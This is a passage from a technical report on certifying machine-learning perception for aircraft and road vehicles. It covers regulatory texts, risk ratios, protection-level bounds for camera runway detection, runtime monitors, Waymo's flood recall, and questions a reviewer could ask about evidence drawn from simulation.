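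| Remaining uncertainty | The random error from a limited number of runs passes for the whole error |

### What aviation authorities ask for

US airworthiness rules already apply to neural networks. They require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures do not create an unacceptable hazard. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service. But there is no agreed way to show compliance. Engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, and they cannot do that with a network's weights.

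The FAA therefore settles the criteria with each applicant in project-specific issue papers. The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the network, then tests of the whole system and the aircraft. It scheduled position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026 and gave no date for general advisory circulars. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, still recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes.

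Europe's AI rules for aviation are still proposals. EASA published the first set, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI built into products now start in August 2028, according to Pala (2026), *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*.

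EASA also publishes a concept paper with more detailed guidance, and released its third issue for comment in June 2026. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and representative data. It also proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if the output goes unchecked into safety work. The same principle would presumably apply to a world model that generates test images.

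SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for airborne machine learning called ED-324/ARP6983. It was due in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to SAE International (2025), the draft covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to assurance level C, which corresponds to failures rated "major". Under Balduzzi and colleagues' hazard ratings, the draft could therefore cover a landing camera used in clear daylight with a pilot watching, but not a fully autonomous landing.

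### A standard with a simulated number in it

Detect-and-avoid standards come closest to accepting a simulated result as the measure of safety. They use a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

For intruders that do not broadcast their position, the industry standard ASTM F3442 limits the risk ratio for near-collisions to 0.3, so the system has to prevent at least 70% of them. The limit is 0.5 for losing safe separation, which is less severe. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation*, an FAA-funded study, compared these limits with how well human pilots see and avoid each other. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 137 pilots in flight and used the results to simulate thousands of encounters. The simulated ratios for pilots were mostly in line with the standard. This support for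 the limits also comes from simulation, but the simulation used measurements of real pilots.

A low risk ratio can mislead if it covers only some kinds of encounters. In the AVOIDDS study, 14.3% of encounters still ended in a near-collision, which gives a risk ratio of 0.143. That is well below 0.3, but it applies only to simplified, nearly head-on encounters. The camera in the Canadian flight trials missed all 18 intruders below the horizon. If half of all near-collisions involve such intruders, a camera that misses them all cannot have a ratio below 0.5, however well it detects intruders against the sky.

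Dividing one simulated rate by another cancels some errors, such as a wrong estimate of how often aircraft meet, but not errors in the sensor model, which affect only the rate simulated with the system.

### The rules for road vehicles

The UN's rules on automated driving deal with simulation more explicitly. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which governs vehicle approval in countries that apply it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The forum also adopted a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws.

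Both require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The technical regulation sets no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to keep monitoring vehicles in service, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations.

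Virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. That would be close to requiring them to state the validated region. Guidance on judging a simulator's credibility was still in draft before the September 2026 session and is not meant to add obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

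ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard for the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but not produce a clear enough image in low sun. The standard describes several test methods, including simulation.

| Text | Position in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US airworthiness rules | In force | Yes |
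| FAA roadmap | Published plan | No |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and third concept paper | Proposals | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No |
| ASTM F3442 | Published | Only where an authority requires it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Once in force, in countries that apply it |
| UN global technical regulation | Adopted June 2026 | Through national law |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Only where a law or contract requires it |

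None of these texts provides for approval based on a simulated failure rate alone. The UN rules are the clearest, since they also require track and real-world tests. In aviation, an applicant has to agree with the authority on how much weight simulation can be given.

### A bound calculated during the approach

A failure rate describes approaches in general, but an autopilot also needs a way to check whether the current position estimate can be trusted. Satellite navigation uses a protection level, an upper bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a measurement is faulty and the fault goes undetected. If the bound exceeds the alert limit, the software marks the system as unavailable. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues adapt this method to a camera that locates the corners of a runway.

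Their calculation assumes a typical size for ordinary errors and a probability that a corner is badly misplaced, for example because the network has picked the wrong edge. For each corner, the software finds the misplacement that would shift the aircraft's estimated position the most while leaving the least mismatch for the consistency check to detect. It takes the worst case and adds a margin for ordinary errors:

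$$\mathrm{PL}=\Big(\max_S g_S\Big)\,\lambda+k\,\sigma$$

Here $g_S$ is the position error per unit of mismatch when corner $S$ is wrong, and $\lambda$ is the largest mismatch that still has a non-negligible chance of passing the check. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position error from ordinary noise, and $k$ depends on the permitted risk. The software calculates a separate bound for each direction.

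The example runway is 3 km long and 50 m wide. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume an error of 1 pixel in each corner coordinate, a 1 in 10,000 chance that any given corner is badly wrong, and a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000. Half of that risk is for ordinary errors and half for faults. With four corners, about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault, so the consistency check may miss

$$\frac{0.000005}{0.0004}=1.25\%$$

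of the worst-case faults.

From 2 km away, the bound on distance along the approach is more than 700 m, while the sideways and vertical bounds are between 24 and 52 m. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, the bounds shrink to less than 140 m along the approach, 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. At 1 km, using 30 points on the runway instead of 4 cuts the bound along the approach from over 400 m to under 26 m. But this assumes that the points' errors are independent, and glare could easily shift several neighbouring points together.

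The bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. The table shows what happens in the four-corner example if one assumption is wrong and the software doesn't account for the error.

| Assumption | Suppose instead | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Corner errors of 1 pixel | 2.9 pixels | At 1 km, the bound should be more than 1,160 m, not just over 400 m |
| Each corner badly wrong in 1 in 10,000 images | 1 in 1,000 | Undetected faults can reach five times the total permitted risk |
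| Corners fail independently | A mistaken edge shifts two corners together in 1 in 10,000 images | These images alone are ten times as common as the permitted risk allows |

The factor of 2.9 comes from Daedalean's network. On unfamiliar runways, only 27% of its errors fell within one stated standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, their true standard deviation was 2.9 times the stated one. The bound grows in proportion to the pixel error. The consistency check would give little warning, because about three-quarters of images would still pass it.

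The fault probability is harder to establish. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but no comparable record exists for networks that locate runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues chose 1 in 10,000 for illustration and leave measuring the real value to future work. Assuming 1 in 1,000 instead would lengthen the bound by only about 15%. Above roughly 1.3 in 1,000, though, images with two or more misplaced corners would account for the entire permitted risk. The method cannot reliably detect these faults from four corners, so it could give no valid bound.

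A developer could estimate the fault probability in simulation, but would need real images to check it. If simulated glare is too mild, for example, the assumed probability will be too low, and so will every bound the aircraft calculates in flight.

### Monitors and their own misses

A safety claim limited to a validated region also requires a way to keep the system inside that region. If the developer of the hypothetical landing system excludes fog from the claim, they could use a rule based on airport weather reports or a monitor that compares each camera image with the images used in testing.

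If the monitor sometimes lets the system operate outside the region, the failure rate per attempted approach becomes

$$P=\sum_{c\ \text{inside}}w_c\,p_c+\sum_{c\ \text{outside}}w_c\,p_c\,m_c$$

where $w_c$ is the exposure, $p_c$ the failure probability, and $m_c$ the monitor's miss rate among approaches on which perception would fail. That miss rate can be much higher than the overall one. A monitor that uses the same camera may be confused by the same light.

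In the simulated example, clear days and nights contribute 0.000038 failures per approach, and fog would add 0.00014. If the monitor misses 10% of the failing approaches in fog, the total is 0.000052. If it stops 90% of all foggy approaches but only half of the ones where perception fails, the total is 0.000108, more than twice as high.

Showing with 95% confidence that $m_c$ is below 10% requires the monitor to catch 29 failing approaches out of 29. At a failure rate of 5% in night fog, collecting 29 failures would take about 580 approaches. A safeguard that does not depend on the camera, such as the airport's visibility report, is therefore worth adding, although the report may be out of date or come from another part of the airfield.

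False alarms also matter. A monitor that rejected 1% of good approaches shortly before landing would cause late go-arounds at ten times the rate the FAA allows for conventional landing systems.

In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. One question the FAA says researchers still have to answer is why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. For a landing, the answer may be that the backup can safely abandon the approach but cannot land. It can abandon the approach safely only if the monitor acts while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away.

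### Waymo's flood recall

A vehicle can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. An open-loop test that measured only whether the car detected the water would have counted this as a success. To reveal the failure, the test would also have to cover what the car did next.

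The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which is the number running the software, not the number of failures. The report gives no mileage or count of flooded roads encountered, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It also does not mention simulation, and the recall is not evidence for or against Waymo's simulator. Waymo has published a simulated flooded cul-de-sac from its world model, but that does not show how the company tested this situation.

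The case shows what monitoring in service can add. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter flooded, higher-speed roads, but they do not change what a car does if it encounters one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirms that the permanent remedy was still under development in May. Without that remedy, the safety of these cars in floods depended partly on weather information and maps, which also need testing.

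### Whether simulation may replace real tests

Real tests cannot measure the rarest failure rates or safely cover some of the most dangerous conditions. Requiring them can also delay improvements. The FAA points out that developers can update a learned system less often because they must assure each new version. A simulator can repeat a large set of tests in days.

The argument against replacement is that developers can simulate only what they have thought to include. For example, none of the model car's physical failures had appeared in pure simulation. Companies with large simulators still use other tests. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company validates its system through real driving, closed-course tests and simulation, including tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions.

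The case for replacing real tests with simulation is strongest where earlier real tests have already supported the simulator. If the first few hundred clear-day approaches matched the simulation, another thousand at the same airports may add little. The first approaches in night fog or with a new camera are much harder to replace, because nobody yet knows what the simulator has left out.

If a software update includes retraining the network on images from the simulator used to test it, the simulated improvement may not exist in reality. Testing the update on a small random sample of real approaches is a useful safeguard. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of revealing a new fault that affects 5% of approaches, but would probably miss one that affects 1 in 1,000.

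### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly counts as a failure, and per what unit? If the system detects a hazard and the vehicle drives into it anyway, does that count?
2. Where do the exposure figures come from, and what happens to the total if the worst condition is twice as common?
3. Which condition contributes most to the total, and how many real tests took place in it?
4. How many different airports, aircraft and days do the tests include?
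5. Do the runs reflect ordinary use, or did a search concentrate on failures? If it did, how did the developer weight the results, and could a single unseen failure have changed the estimate?
6. Did any of the training images come from the simulator used for testing?
7. In the paired tests, how many simulated passes failed in reality, and how did the developer choose those tests?
8. Can the simulator reproduce the failures that have already occurred in real use?
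9. Did the simulated and real tests use the same software on the same kind of computer, and is that the version going into service?
10. Which assumptions about error sizes and fault probabilities have no real data behind them, and how much worse does the result get if they are wrong by a factor of ten?
11. What stops the system from operating outside the validated region, and how often does that safeguard miss when perception is also failing?
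12. What event in service would make the developer restrict the system or withdraw the claim, and who would notice it?
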